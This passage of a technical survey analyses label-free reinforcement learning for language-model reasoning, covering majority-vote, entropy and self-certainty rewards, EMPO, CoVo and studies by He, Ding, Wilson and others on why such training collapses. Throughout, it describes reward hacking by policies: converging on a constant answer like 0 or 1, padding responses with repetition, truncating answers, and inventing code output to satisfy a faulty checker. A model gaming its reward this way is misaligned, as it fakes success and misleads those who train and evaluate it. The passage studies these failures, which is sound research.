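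The thresholds don't remove the incentive to agree on a wrong answer. If five of eight rollouts are right and three share a wrong answer, H is 0.66 nats, the same as if the five were wrong and the three right. EMPO trains on both questions and favours the larger cluster in both. The expected reward is still highest when every rollout gives the same answer. If a policy drifted towards a constant answer, its entropy would pass through the permitted range on one question after another, and the filter would stop the training only once agreement was nearly complete. EMPO also has no KL penalty to slow the drift. Zhang, Wu and colleagues' training curves show accuracy rising as semantic entropy falls, which is encouraging, but Self-Rewarded Training also looked healthy until its peak.

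### Scoring the steps as well as the answer

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, noted that a policy could earn a majority-vote reward by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. Their method, CoVo, therefore also examines the steps leading to the answer. It builds on a pattern they found in untrained models, where the steps in correct responses tend to point towards the final answer early and keep pointing there, while those in incorrect responses waver for longer.

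CoVo splits each trace into T steps and collects the different final answers in the group. Before each step, it computes how probable each answer is under the policy as the immediate continuation, averaging the log-probability over the answer's tokens. A trace's *consistency* is the fraction of these points at which its own answer is the most probable. Its *volatility* is the position of the last point at which its own answer isn't the most probable, divided by T. For example, if a trace has ten points, numbered 0 to 9, and its own answer is the most probable at all of them except 0, 1 and 4, its consistency is 0.7 and its volatility is 0.4.

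The simplest reward is consistency minus volatility, averaged over all traces with the same answer. To reduce the effect of outliers, Zhang, Yao and colleagues instead turn each trace into a vector, with consistency as its length and volatility as its angle, and use the length of the average vector:

$$r=\frac{1}{G}\left\|\sum_{i=1}^{G}\mathrm{Con}_i\,(\cos \mathrm{Vol}_i,\ \sin \mathrm{Vol}_i)\right\|$$

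Here, G is the number of traces with that answer. In this version, volatility lowers the reward only when it differs among traces that share an answer. If all the vectors have the same angle, the length of their average is the average consistency, whatever the angle is.

On MATH500, CoVo raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy from 63.6 to 68.2 per cent, compared with 67.8 for majority voting and 67.4 for both EMPO and GRPO with gold rewards. CoVo's lead over majority voting is two questions out of 500, too small to show that it is better. Comparing accuracies also does not test whether CoVo resists reward hacking.

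CoVo probably makes the constant answer harder to learn than majority voting does. When a policy first writes 0 after correctly working out 68.4 grams, its reasoning still makes 68.4 the more probable answer, so the response has low consistency and receives less reward than one that ends in 68.4. Majority voting does not penalize this mismatch between reasoning and answer.

But the policy being trained also supplies the probabilities. Once it has a strong habit of answering 0, 0 may be its most probable answer at every point in a response, even before it has written any working. Such a response has a consistency of 1 and a volatility of 0, so it would receive a higher reward than a real attempt that settles on its answer gradually, which might have the 0.7 and 0.4 of the earlier example. It is an open question whether a policy trained with CoVo ever reaches this point, and a long run on a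 dataset like DAPO could answer it.

CoVo also adds a "curiosity" bonus for steps made of improbable tokens, to keep responses varied enough to compare. The bonus is smaller when the model's token distribution is far from uniform. But the bonus measures variety in the text rather than in the answers, so near-random text followed by a boxed answer of 1 would receive a large bonus.

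## Five uncertainty rewards trained until they fail

The earlier experiments mostly tested one or two rewards at a time, with different models, questions and stopping points. He et al. trained one model on one set of questions with five rewards: majority vote, self-certainty, token entropy, length-normalised log-probability and whole-sequence probability. They kept training past peak performance to see how each reward failed. They also analysed mathematically how majority-vote training changes a model's answers to a single question, and concluded that collapse is inevitable for rewards of this kind.

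### How a majority grows

The usual training objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy. The policy that maximises it is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a majority-vote reward, the formula multiplies the probability of every response that ends in the majority answer by e^(1/β), leaves the others alone and then rescales. If the majority responses had a total probability of p, their new total is

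$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

Each step multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by e^(1/β). With β = 1 and p starting at 0.60, the odds rise from 1.5 to 4.1, 11.1 and 30.1 over three steps, and p rises to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97. If the majority answer is right, p is also the accuracy on this question. If it is wrong and all the other responses are right, accuracy falls from 0.40 to 0.20, 0.08 and 0.03.

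This calculation resets the reference to the current policy at every step. If the reference stayed at the initial policy, the optimum would never move and p would stop at 0.80. In practice, even a fixed reference would barely restrain p. With a typical KL penalty of β = 0.005, e^(1/β) is e^200, which would allow p to come indistinguishably close to 1. Most of the runs by He and colleagues had no KL penalty.

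Their theorem states that p converges to 1, so in the limit every response ends in the initial majority answer. It assumes that the majority answer never changes and that each real update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance from p to p′. The main statement assumes only that p keeps rising, which isn't enough because a sequence can rise forever and still level off at 0.8. The proof uses the stronger assumption. Once p is close to 1, a full step multiplies the remaining gap, 1 − p, by about e^(−1/β), which is 0.37 when β = 1.

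To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained separately on each of four MATH problems with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answer to each problem never changed, and its share of the responses rose from between 6.6 and 15.1 per cent at the start to between 98.5 and 99.8 per cent after 50 steps. But the main experiments used eight rollouts, and an answer with a probability of 6.6 per cent is missing from more than half of all groups of eight. When answers are this scattered, the early votes depend largely on chance, and the majority answer can change.

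If the theorem held for every question, accuracy would end at the untrained model's majority-vote accuracy, which is the share of questions whose initial majority answer is right. This is usually higher than the untrained model's average accuracy. Accuracy can fall to nearly zero only if right majority answers become wrong, which the theorem's assumptions rule out.

Training can also end above the level the theorem predicts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 68.1 per cent after majority-vote training on test questions, while a vote over 1,024 samples from the model before this training scored 50.8. (He and colleagues label the test as the 2024 AIME, but Zuo and colleagues reported 68.1 for this model on AMC and 40.2 on the AIME.) An account that treats each question separately explains neither outcome.

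The paper only sketches a proof for the other rewards, arguing that all of them except self-certainty are higher for more probable responses, so training makes those responses more probable still. This is true of whole-sequence probability but not of rewards that average over tokens. For example, ten tokens at 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, while a hundred tokens at 0.95 each have a joint probability of only 0.006, yet the longer response has the higher average log-probability.

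### Short answers, repetition and slow decline

For the comparison, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, the 17,000-problem set on which Self-Rewarded Training had collapsed. Each step used 64 problems with eight rollouts per problem, so one pass through the set took about 270 steps. They tuned the settings for each reward separately and tested on AMC and the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

At first, majority voting matched or beat gold rewards on all three tests. Later, accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. Majority voting and self-certainty declined most slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass. With whole-sequence probability as the reward, responses kept getting shorter. With token entropy or length-normalised log-probability, the policy filled its responses with repeated text.

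The responses are short because the reward multiplies token probabilities. If each token has probability 0.9, ten tokens have a joint probability of 0.35 and a hundred have 0.00003. Suppose one of eight rollouts has ten tokens and the other seven have a hundred each. GRPO gives the short response an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others −0.38, the same as if only the short response were correct, even though it may be a bare guess.

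Averaging removes this bias but lets a model raise its reward by padding its answer with repetition. A model that has already written the same phrase several times is nearly certain how it continues, so repeated tokens have low entropy. For example, 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 nats total 50 nats. Adding 100 repeated tokens at 0.01 nats each raises the total by only 1, so the average falls to 51/200, or 0.255. With 900 repeated tokens, it falls to 0.059. Padding also raises the average log-probability, since tokens with a probability near 1 have a logarithm near 0.

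He et al. suggest that averaging the log-probability would probably reduce the bias towards short answers, but that average is one of their five rewards, and it led to repetition. Adding up entropies instead of averaging them, as Agarwal et al. did, means that padding slightly lowers the reward, because it raises the total entropy from 50 to 51 in the example. However, every necessary reasoning step also lowers the reward.

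A majority vote does not depend on length, which helps explain why it declined more slowly. Self-certainty's stability is harder to explain, because self-certainty is also an average and the same padding can raise it. He and colleagues attribute the stability to a gentler form of sharpening. Self-certainty also produced little improvement in their tuning runs, so it may have done less harm because it changed the policy less. Both rewards failed in the longer training runs of *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). After ten passes through the MATH problems, training on self-certainty ended in over-confident repetition, and training on majority voting ended in near-zero accuracy.

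### Different settings, later collapse

To test whether bad settings alone could explain a collapse, He and colleagues varied four settings one at a time for each reward. The standard run for majority voting used a sampling temperature of 1.0, one update per batch, eight rollouts and no KL penalty, and completed a full pass without collapsing.

| Change to the standard run | Effect on majority-vote training |
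|---|---|
| Temperature of 0.6 or 0.8 | Accuracy of the votes became unstable |
| Temperature of 1.2 | Stable for longer, but with a lower peak |
| 64 small updates per batch | Collapse within 20 steps |
| KL penalty of 0.005 | Collapse delayed by only about 40 steps; more erratic training |
| 16 rollouts per problem | Collapse within 220 steps |
| 32 rollouts per problem | Collapse within 180 steps |

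Splitting a batch into 64 updates does damage because most of those updates use votes from a policy that has since changed. The effect of more rollouts is more surprising, since a larger vote should give a more reliable label. He and colleagues suggest that a larger vote also strengthens the push towards the majority answer, whether or not that answer is right.

The certainty rewards mostly responded similarly, although the two entropy-type rewards and whole-sequence probability lasted longer at a temperature of 1.2. Self-certainty was again the exception, as the number of rollouts and updates per batch made little difference to it, and a KL penalty kept it from collapsing during the run.

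Combining all the helpful settings delayed collapse until around step 1,000, or about four passes through the data. Depending on the settings, the same model collapsed after anywhere from under 20 steps to about 1,000, so the search doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the model's prior determines when collapse comes "rather than engineering choices". The search does support the narrower claim that tuning these four settings delays collapse without preventing it, with self-certainty as a partial exception.

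### Training on one problem at a time

Accuracy averaged over thousands of questions can't show whether early gains come from correcting wrong answers or from giving right ones more consistently. He et al. therefore picked 25 MATH500 problems at random and trained a fresh copy of the model on each for 100 updates, with length-normalised log-probability as the reward. They tracked whether the model answered correctly when it always chose the most probable token.

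Of the 25 answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22 problems, the model just became more certain of its original answer.

The result on each problem depended on whether the rollout with the highest reward was usually right. It usually was for the two problems that improved, even though the model's most probable answer was wrong at the start. On the problem that got worse, the highest-reward rollout alternated between right and wrong.

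Training on one problem also affected others. The researchers chose six problems on which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong, trained a model on each, and tested it on the two problems that had improved in the earlier runs. Both test answers went from wrong to right in all six runs, even though the training reinforced wrong answers.

This shows that an update made for one problem can change the answer to another, but not how often the change is an improvement. The answers to both test problems were already known to improve when the model became more certain, whereas a random selection would have included problems like the one whose answer got worse.

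### Why 32 problems are safer than 512

Zuo and colleagues trained on small test sets without a collapse, while Shafayat and colleagues saw one on DAPO. Those studies differed in several ways, so He and colleagues varied only the number of problems. They drew random subsets of DAPO with between 32 and 16,384 problems and trained on each for 600 steps, with 32 problems per step and majority voting as the reward.

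Training stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems but led to reward hacking on 512 or more. When the smaller runs were repeated with three random seeds, every 512-problem run collapsed and no 32-problem run did. Too much repetition can't be the cause of the collapse, since 600 steps go through 32 problems 600 times but through 512 problems fewer than 38 times.

In a separate comparison of whole datasets, reward hacking appeared within one pass through larger sets of 40,000 and 56,000 problems, but not within one pass through MATH or DAPO. This comparison is less informative because a pass through a larger set also takes more steps, so it can't separate the effect of variety from that of longer training.

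He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set makes the policy overfit a few problems without changing its general behaviour. As evidence, they report that its KL divergence from the initial policy was 0.057 after 600 steps with 32 problems, and about twice that with 512. These figures are presumably averages per token, since a policy that goes from giving an answer half the time to always giving it must diverge by at least log 2, or 0.69 nats, over the whole response. At 0.057 nats per token, a 1,000-token response would have a divergence of 57 nats. The policy trained on 32 problems changed less than the one trained on 512, but its change was not necessarily small.

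According to Shafayat and colleagues, the policy soon agrees with itself on every question in a small test set and then stops learning, which may account for part of the result. Neither this explanation nor the earlier one accounts for why a larger set would draw different questions towards the same answer. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) attributes this effect to parameters that all the questions share.

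Training on small sets stayed stable even when the votes were wrong. Using 64 samples per problem from the untrained model, He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which a wrong answer had more than 40 per cent of the votes. During training, the vote was right on only one or two problems at a few early steps, and on none after step 100. Accuracy on AMC and the 2024 AIME still rose.

Without a control, that result is limited evidence about reasoning. Some of the rise may come from the base model learning to finish and box its answers, and training it on the same 32 problems with random rewards would show how much. Wrong votes on some questions may also have contributed, since Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that such votes can still produce useful updates for other questions.

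Majority-vote training on the 40 problems of AMC stayed stable and improved accuracy on both AMC and the 2024 AIME. In a run on all of DAPO with the same batch size, accuracy rose and then fell, as before. Test-time training on a small, fixed set of questions is therefore much less likely to collapse than continued training on new ones.

### Using the time to collapse as a measurement

Some models train much longer than others before they fail. In majority-vote runs on DAPO, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had learned from long reasoning traces, was still getting correct rewards more than 80 per cent of the time when training ended. He et al. propose using this difference to decide which models are worth training with gold rewards.

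*Model Collapse Step* is the first training step at which fewer than 1 per cent of the majority-vote rewards agree with gold rewards. Among seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those that collapsed later improved more on the 2024 AIME after one pass of gold-reward training. The measure predicted these gains better than the gap between pass@256 and pass@1 did, and random guessing on multiple-choice questions can't inflate it.

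It also takes less compute. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the seven runs took 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. By the paper's estimate, they used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven models on gold rewards.

The paper says the measure needs no correct answers, but the measure's definition compares every reward with a gold reward. A trainer without an answer key would have to watch for another sign, such as the majority-vote reward approaching 1, but that can also happen when a model answers the questions correctly.

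A policy can also collapse completely without crossing the 1 per cent threshold. In the majority-vote run by Ye and colleagues, the policy came to answer 1 to every question, and accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 per cent. It fell no further because 1 was the correct answer to about 2.4 per cent of the questions.

The evidence that the measure predicts gains is also weak. Three of the seven models collapsed in under 25 steps, and the other four took more than 110. A large difference between these two groups could produce a strong correlation even if the measure couldn't rank the models within either group. A trainer would most need the measure when choosing among similar models.

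### Is collapse inevitable?

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about self-certainty, reporting that scoring with the updated policy prevents reward exploitation and keeps training stable. The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions. The main runs of Intuitor, the method Zhao, Kang and colleagues introduced, made one pass through MATH, which took 58 steps for the smaller models and 117 for the 7B and 14B models. He and colleagues also saw no collapse from self-certainty within one pass. Stability over such short runs is not evidence against a collapse at step 1,000.

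The argument that collapse is inevitable also has gaps. The theorem shows that a majority answer takes over if it never changes, which is harmful only where that answer is wrong. The 32-problem runs didn't collapse in 600 steps, so the claim can hold at most for large and varied question sets. The models were also small. The main results come from one with 1.7 billion parameters, and the comparisons with others go up to 8 billion.

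Within that range, larger models didn't last longer. Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the 8B version of OctoThinker, a Llama model with extra mathematical training, failed about 40 steps before the 3B version. Ye and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B-Base avoided an immediate collapse under majority voting but still declined late in training, so a moderately larger model would probably fail too.

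These results are weaker evidence about a model whose majority answer is right on nearly every training question. Sharpening would do such a model little harm, but the model would also learn little from those questions.

Ye and colleagues' change to the update gives a better reason to doubt that collapse is inevitable. They still reward agreement among the model's answers, without an answer key, but exclude the tokens inside the answer box from the update. The reward can then strengthen the reasoning that led to a popular answer, but it can't directly make the answer itself more probable. They chose this because accuracy in ordinary majority-vote training had collapsed just as the final answers lost their variety, which suggested that the policy was raising its reward by making common answer tokens more probable. Their later finding that the probabilities of answer tokens in such training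 moved away from the starting model much faster than those of reasoning tokens is consistent with this explanation.

Training stayed stable for ten passes through MATH when the answer tokens were left out, and accuracy stayed close to that of a run with gold rewards. When the answer tokens were put back, training collapsed again. With these tokens at a quarter of their normal weight, training remained stable. At half weight it slowly got worse, and at three quarters it collapsed quickly.

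At least one engineering choice outside the four that He and colleagues varied can therefore prevent collapse for much longer than one pass, though it may not do so indefinitely. Ye and colleagues present a proof that their method prevents collapse, but the proof shows only that the update no longer acts directly on the answer tokens. The answer still depends on the text before it, and the reward still acts on that text. A policy could learn to write "so the result is 1" just before the box on every question, and the answer inside would then be 1.

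## When wrong majority votes cancel out and when they spread

Majority-vote training sometimes turns a wrong majority answer into a right one, which it could never do if it only sharpened each problem separately. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority-vote rewards on problems from a set of 29,000, then tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH500, nearly all of which were absent from that set. Before training, the majority of 64 samples was wrong on 66 of the 134. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, or 20 per cent. Sampling again without further training can also change close votes, but Wilson and colleagues estimate that this would have corrected only about 7 per cent. Of the 68 majorities that were right before training, three became wrong.

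Formatting may account for some of the repairs, because at the start of training a third of the model's responses had no readable answer and so didn't count in the vote. But the policy never trained on the test problems, so the repairs must come from updates made for other problems. He and colleagues had seen this on a small scale, when training on one problem corrected the answers to two others. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so improvements on one can spread to others. Ding argues that errors spread the same way until the policy collapses.

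### Each problem moves with the batch

A training step adds up the gradients of all the problems in a batch, where a problem's gradient is the parameter change computed from its own rollouts and rewards. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Wilson and colleagues found that a small step along a problem's own gradient changed the model's output on that problem less than twice as much as a step along another problem's gradient did. With 64 or 128 problems in a batch, the other problems therefore cause most of the change in the model's output on any one problem. The problem's own gradient accounted for less than 0.4 per cent of that change on two Qwen3 models, and for 0.83 per cent on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

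A wrong label thus has little effect on the problem it belongs to. In Qwen3-4B-Base's first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems where at least one rollout was right. By a linear approximation, the update based on votes still raised the chance of a right answer on 82 per cent of them. The effect on the model depends on how the errors from all the wrong labels add up.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

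Call the update that correct answers would have produced from the same rollouts the gold update. Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into a part along the gold update and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{vote}}=(1-s)\,G_{\text{gold}}+E_\perp$$

The *shrinkage* s is the fraction of the gold update missing from the majority-vote update, and it acts much like a lower learning rate. The *misdirection* E⊥ is a vector that moves the policy in a direction the gold update would not. At the start of training on Qwen3-4B-Base, the misdirection was 0.43 times as long as the gold update, and shrinkage was slightly negative, at −0.055. By step 20, the misdirection had fallen to 0.24 and shrinkage was 0.02, so the two updates were 14 degrees apart.

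Whether misdirection matters in a large batch depends on how vectors add. For B vectors with typical length ℓ and average pairwise alignment ρ, the length of the sum is

$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{B}v_i\Big\|=\ell\sqrt{B\,\big(1+(B-1)\rho\big)}$$

If the vectors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the length of their sum grows like √B, as in a random walk. If they share even a weak common direction, the length eventually grows in proportion to B. On problems where the majority answer was right, Wilson and colleagues measured an alignment of 0.022 between gold gradients. The table uses that figure and assumes that half the problems have wrong labels, that every gradient and every error has length 1, and that every error is perpendicular to the gold update.

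| Problems in the batch | Length of the gold update | Misdirection relative to gold, unrelated errors | Misdirection relative to gold, errors aligned at 0.022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.6 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| 256 | 41 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| 4,096 | 611 | 0.07 | 0.50 |

Unrelated errors increasingly cancel out as the batch grows, even when half the labels are wrong. But if the errors share a direction, their combined effect stays at least half the size of the gold update, however large the batch. Wilson and colleagues call this shared direction *error coherence* and argue that it matters more than the error rate.

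The measured errors were nearly unrelated to each other. Their average alignment was 0.0004 on problems where the majority was right and 0.0002 where it was wrong, about the same as for random rewards. Errors can occur even where the majority was right because the majority came from a separate set of samples. The gold signal overtakes the problem-specific part of the gradients at about 50 problems, and most training runs use more than that.

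### Comparing the updates on five models

Two gold updates from different problems don't point the same way either, since much of each gradient is specific to its problem. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the problems into halves A and B and used the agreement between the two gold updates as a benchmark. They then corrected for the noise in each half:

$$c=\frac{\cos(\text{vote}_A,\ \text{gold}_B)}{\sqrt{\cos(\text{gold}_A,\ \text{gold}_B)\ \cos(\text{vote}_A,\ \text{vote}_B)}}$$

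A value of 1 means that the two updates would point the same way in a very large batch.

| Model before training | Gold with gold | Votes with gold | Corrected value c (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
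| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

They then corrupted gold rewards on purpose. Suppose each reward of 0 or 1 flips with probability ε. A reward r then has an expected value of ε + (1 − 2ε)r. Subtracting the group average removes the first ε, so the expected update is the gold update multiplied by 1 − 2ε. Flipping 30 per cent of rewards at random should therefore shrink the update to 40 per cent of its length without turning it. For comparison, Wilson and colleagues flipped the same share by a rule that applied to every problem, marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the corrected values were:

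| Rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| about 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| about 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values above 1 reflect estimation error. When the length rule flips 30 per cent of rewards, the update points slightly away from the gold direction.

Certainty rewards fall between these cases, because a preference for confident text applies to every problem. On the same model, Intuitor's self-certainty reward scored 0.90, or 0.97 after a correction for response length. On Qwen2.5-7B, the correction raised its score from 0.54 to 0.96. On the two Llama models, the correction didn't help, and the corrected scores were 0.79 and 0.76. Wilson and colleagues also tried picking one rollout at random and rewarding all those that agreed with it. On average this rewards each answer in proportion to its frequency, as EMPO does, and it scored 0.96 on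 Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

These values describe models before training, and a high one doesn't guarantee stability. Majority voting scores about 1 and still collapses in long runs.

### Why gold training still ends ahead

Wilson and colleagues trained a second copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems in the same order, but with gold rewards. After 20 steps, average accuracy on MATH500 had risen by 23.7 points with vote rewards and 26.2 with gold rewards. The accuracy of a 64-sample majority vote rose only from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent with vote rewards, compared with 84.5 per cent with gold rewards. Training on votes mostly taught the model to give the answer in one attempt that it would otherwise have reached by voting.

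Doubling the batch to 512 problems didn't close the gap, so the gap can't be due to too little ordinary averaging. Errors that build up from step to step may be part of the cause. The sum of unrelated errors would grow roughly like the square root of the number of steps. Over nine steps, the sum of the actual errors grew slightly faster than that, but much more slowly than the sum of the gold updates. The average cosine between errors at different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for gold.

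The gradient comparison also leaves out problems on which every rollout gets the same gold reward, because they contribute nothing to the gold update. This excluded 92 of the 256 problems in Qwen3-4B-Base's first batch. The reported counts imply that no rollout solved any of these 92, so a vote on them could only reward a wrong answer. Including them raised the misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75 of the gold update's length, but the corrected cosine stayed at 0.985, within error of 1.

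The runs were 26 steps long, far shorter than those in which voting on large datasets collapsed. They covered one model, from a family that improves even with random rewards. By the end of the vote run, the gap between the majority-vote reward and accuracy on the training problems had widened from 0.09 to 0.15, an early symptom of collapse. The gap barely changed in the gold run.

### How a common answer can take over

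Ding studies how a collapse develops, using a model simple enough to solve. Every problem has two possible answers, + and −. The policy's preference on a problem is a *logit* z, the logarithm of the odds of +, so the probability of + is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). When three rollouts vote, training on one problem alone moves z at an average rate proportional to

$$F(z)=p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This is positive if the policy is more likely to answer +, negative if it is more likely to answer −, and close to zero once it almost always gives the same answer. On each problem, training therefore tends to make the policy's more likely answer even more likely, until the policy almost always gives it.

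Now let N problems share a parameter v:

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v$$

Here u_i belongs to problem i alone, and the coupling λ sets how strongly v moves every problem. In a language model, v could stand for a general habit of answering 1. Suppose half the problems lean towards + by an amount a and half towards − by the same amount. Their pushes on v cancel. Then sampling noise shifts all the logits slightly towards +, by w. The average push on v becomes

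$$\tfrac12\big[F(a+w)-F(a-w)\big]\approx F'(a)\,w$$

where F′ is the slope of F. If F is still rising at a, the problems that lean towards + push harder than the others push back, and the shift grows. This happens as long as a is below 1.317, which means that the favoured answer has a probability below 79 per cent. Above that level F is falling, and the shift shrinks.

The outcome depends on a race between two rates. Each problem receives only a fraction 1/N of the training, while the shared parameter receives a signal from all of it:

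$$\frac{da}{dt}=\frac{F(a)}{N},\qquad \frac{dw}{dt}=\lambda^2F'(a)\,w$$

The coupling appears squared because it governs both how much each problem moves v and how much v moves each problem. Dividing the second equation by the first and adding up the growth until a reaches 1.317 gives

$$\ln(\text{growth of }w)=\lambda^2N\,G(a),\qquad G(a)=\ln\frac{F(1.317)}{F(a)}$$

More problems don't make the common push stronger. They give it more time, because each problem takes longer to settle.

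For an initial logit of 0.5, the favoured answer has a probability of 0.622, so F is 0.0576. At 1.317, F is 0.0962, which gives G = ln(0.0962/0.0576) = 0.514. Ding's simulations put the threshold for collapse at a log-growth of about 2.6, which means that the first small shift has grown about thirteenfold. With a coupling of 0.1, the critical number of problems is

$$N_c\approx\frac{2.6}{0.1^2\times0.514}\approx 506$$

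With 32 problems, the shift would grow by only 18 per cent. The coupling of 0.1 is an illustrative value that nobody has measured in a language model, and doubling it would cut the critical number to about a quarter. The result therefore doesn't predict He and colleagues' finding that training was stable on 128 problems and failed on 512.

### Simulations and a small Transformer

Ding simulated the model with real sampling and voting. The initial majority was right on 80 per cent of problems. Above the critical number, every problem ended with the same answer, the majority-vote reward went to 1 and accuracy fell to 50 per cent. With the settings of the worked example, the fitted critical number was 536. As the coupling rose from 0.035 to 0.28, the critical number fell from 5,750 to 60, close to the predicted 1/λ² dependence. Batch size had a much smaller effect, with an increase from 8 to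 128 problems per step raising the critical number from 355 to 765.

When every problem started with a logit of 1.4 or more, the policy's answer didn't change on any of them, even in runs ten times as long. Less confident policies also stayed stable in runs of that length if they trained on few enough problems. This fits He and colleagues' result that a policy could go through the same 32 problems 600 times without collapsing. At the opposite extreme, Shafayat and colleagues saw a collapse on DAPO about halfway through the first pass, when many of the problems had not yet come up.

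The simulations seem to conflict with another of He and colleagues' results. Increasing the rollouts per problem from 3 to 16 raised Ding's critical number from 548 to 1,557, but in He and colleagues' experiments more rollouts led to earlier collapse. These results could both be true if a larger vote pushes harder towards the majority, as He and colleagues suggest, because collapse would then come sooner when there are already far too many problems for stability.

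To test a real network, Ding trained a small Transformer, the type of network that language models use, to read six digits and decide whether the first three add up to more than the last three. Ding trained it briefly with labels, until it was right 82 to 92 per cent of the time, and then switched to majority-vote training. Collapse was more common with more problems and with higher sampling temperatures, which make the policy less certain. In one set-up, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, and all six did with 512 or more.

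The best evidence for the mechanism comes from removing the shared direction. Ding changed the network so that it takes its output for the original digits and subtracts its output for the same digits with the two halves swapped. This cancels any push that moves every answer the same way. None of 168 runs with this network collapsed, but 335 of 336 did when Ding added a strong shared bias back.

The theory was much worse at predicting which networks would collapse. Ding measured each network's couplings and logits before majority-vote training and ran simulations with those values. The predicted chance of collapse was on the correct side of 50 per cent in 71 per cent of cases, but always predicting collapse would have been right in 73 per cent. On average the simulations gave a 46 per cent chance of collapse, while 71 per cent of runs collapsed. They ranked the risks well, mainly because they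 separated the networks without a shared direction from the rest. In one of the ordinary networks, G rounded to 0.000, which implies almost no growth of a common shift, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed. Changes in the couplings during training explain some of the errors but not this one, because the couplings changed little in the ordinary networks.

Wrong votes can also spread through shared patterns other than a common answer. Ding added a reward for keeping the two answers balanced across the batch. When this reward was large enough, none of 24 runs collapsed to a single answer, but accuracy still fell to about chance. The network had learned a confident, balanced rule that was unrelated to the sums, so checking only for one repeated answer would have missed the failure.

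### When errors share a direction

Wilson and colleagues find that errors cancel, while Ding finds that a shared shift can come to dominate. Which happens depends on whether errors share a direction across problems, and both results can hold at different stages of the same run. Ding's theory needs only a small shared shift at the start, because the votes then amplify it. Wilson and colleagues found a slight alignment between errors at different steps, which could be such a shift or could be harmless. Repeating their gradient measurements during a long run on DAPO, up to the point of collapse, would help to determine which it is.

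The two accounts give different practical advice. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied problems, because unrelated errors then cancel. In Ding's theory, a larger set of problems makes collapse possible. For long runs, He and colleagues' comparison of dataset sizes favours Ding's theory. Neither account gives a reason to avoid large *batches*, which are separate from the size of the dataset.

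They also help explain why freezing the labels has mixed effects. When Wilson and colleagues relabelled rollouts from step 20 with the untrained model's majority answers, the labels were nearly as accurate as current votes, but the update delivered only 63 per cent of the gold component, compared with 98 per cent for current votes. Frozen labels therefore slow learning at that stage, but they also stop the feedback Ding describes, because a shift towards one answer can no longer change the votes. That fits Shafayat and colleagues' finding that training on frozen votes stayed stable.

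In a related experiment, *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) used a faulty answer checker instead of votes. The authors trained a tiny Transformer on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer, and the authors varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13 per cent of accepted responses were wrong. When each problem had a different wrong answer, this share fell to 2.5 per cent after training, because training on the other problems penalised that answer. When all 64 shared one wrong answer, the share averaged 16 per cent, but results varied so much that the rise could be chance. The contrast was far larger with GRPO, where the share rose by 66 percentage points when all 64 shared one wrong answer. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the number of problems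 sharing an error no longer affected the result.

This suggests how a habit of answering 1 might start under majority voting. While 1 wins the vote on only a few problems, training on the others makes it less common. If it starts winning on more of them, it can become more common overall. Li and colleagues used a fixed checker, whereas majority votes change with the policy, which could make the habit spread faster. Their result for rare errors also depends on the learning rate, since at high rates even a wrong answer accepted on one problem became more common.

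Language models show a similar contrast between random and systematic errors. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, again with faulty checkers. Checkers that accepted a random fifth of wrong answers, or rejected a random half of right ones, slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. A checker that accepted every response containing "Certainly" left accuracy stuck below its usual level. One that accepted every response containing "python" brought accuracy close to zero, because the model began writing Python-like code and inventing the output. In one case, a checker with fewer errors did more harm. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer made accuracy collapse, while accepting them on both sides only held it back.

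### Sampling error and systematically wrong majorities

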